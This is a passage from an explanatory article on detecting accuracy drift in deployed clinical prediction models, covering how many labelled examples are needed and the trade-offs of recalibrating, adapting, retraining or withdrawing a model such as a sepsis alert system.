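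### How many labels are enough

Suppose a model's accuracy was p₀ and has fallen to p₁. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, the number of labelled examples needed is about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a five-point fall from 90% to 85%, this is (0.494 + 0.301)² / 0.05², or about 253. Smaller falls need many more:

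| Fall in accuracy | Labelled examples |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 |
| 90% to 85% | 253 |
| 90% to 88% | 1,471 |
| 90% to 89% | 5,728 |

The calculation treats the old accuracy as exactly known. If the old accuracy is instead estimated from a sample of the same size as the new one, each sample needs about 540 examples. Repeating the test every month gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Keeping that risk to 5% a year raises the number of examples needed each month from 253 to about 477.

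The labelled examples must be a random sample of current inputs. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a rare condition. If 7% of patients have sepsis, a model that never predicts it is right about 93% of the time. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% in the share of sepsis cases the model catches requires 253 patients with sepsis, or about 3,600 hospital stays at that rate.

### Choosing a response

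The people in charge should decide before release which results will lead to which response. They should also look for a fault in the data first. If laboratory results have started arriving late, repairing the connection is better than teaching the model to work without them. Otherwise, the main options are these:

| Response | What it needs | How it can make matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain on some inputs | A score that identifies likely errors, and people to handle those cases | Confident errors still get through, and staff may be overloaded |
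| Recalibrate | Recent labels, or old labels with reliable weights | Old labels without weights can make the probabilities less accurate |
| Adapt during use | Recent unlabelled inputs | The model can reinforce its own mistakes |
| Retrain | Enough recent labels and a new round of testing | The labels may reflect the old model's influence, and the new model may fail elsewhere |
| Withdraw | A safe alternative | The alternative may be worse than the model |

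Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities after training. Applying the same increasing function to every patient's probability keeps their ranking the same, so it could correct system A's slope but not its lower AUROC. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) gives an artificial example in which recalibrating on old data made probabilities less accurate on new data than leaving them alone. Importance weights largely fixed this, though they rely on their usual conditions.

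Adaptation during use updates the model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive. One method recalculates the averages a network uses to normalise its internal values, which can help when a new scanner makes every image darker. But if a batch contains mostly sick patients, the method may remove part of the difference between sick and healthy ones. Another method adjusts the parameters to make predictions more confident, so it can raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer from 60% to 95%. This also undermines ATC, because more predictions will exceed its confidence threshold whether or not accuracy has improved. Developers should keep a frozen copy of the original model and compare the two versions on labelled examples.

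Retraining uses labels that the old model may have influenced. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient recovers, the record may show no deterioration, and a new model could learn that such patients are at low risk. An alert can also make a positive label more likely. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had received antibiotics and a test for infection, both of which an alert might prompt a doctor to order. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new model came into use, so any such effect was probably small.

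Withdrawing a model is the right choice when it adds too little to what staff already do. In the 2021 Michigan study, Epic's model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but it raised alerts for 6,971 patients, about 38 for every one of those it identified. A hospital considering withdrawal should weigh the harm of missing such patients against what its staff could do for others in the time they spend on alerts.
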